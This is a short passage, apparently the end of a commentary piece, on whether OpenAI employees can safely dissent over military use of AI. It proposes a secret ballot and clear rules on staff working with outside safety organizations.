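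If OpenAI employees can dissent safely, the 2% who signed the February letter are a fair measure of how many were willing to oppose their leaders over military use. Otherwise, the true number could be several times higher. A secret ballot on the same question would show whether it is. Short of that, OpenAI could do what Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked and explain how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Researchers would then know which conversations could get them fired, and it would be easier to tell whether those who kept quiet did so out of loyalty or fear.
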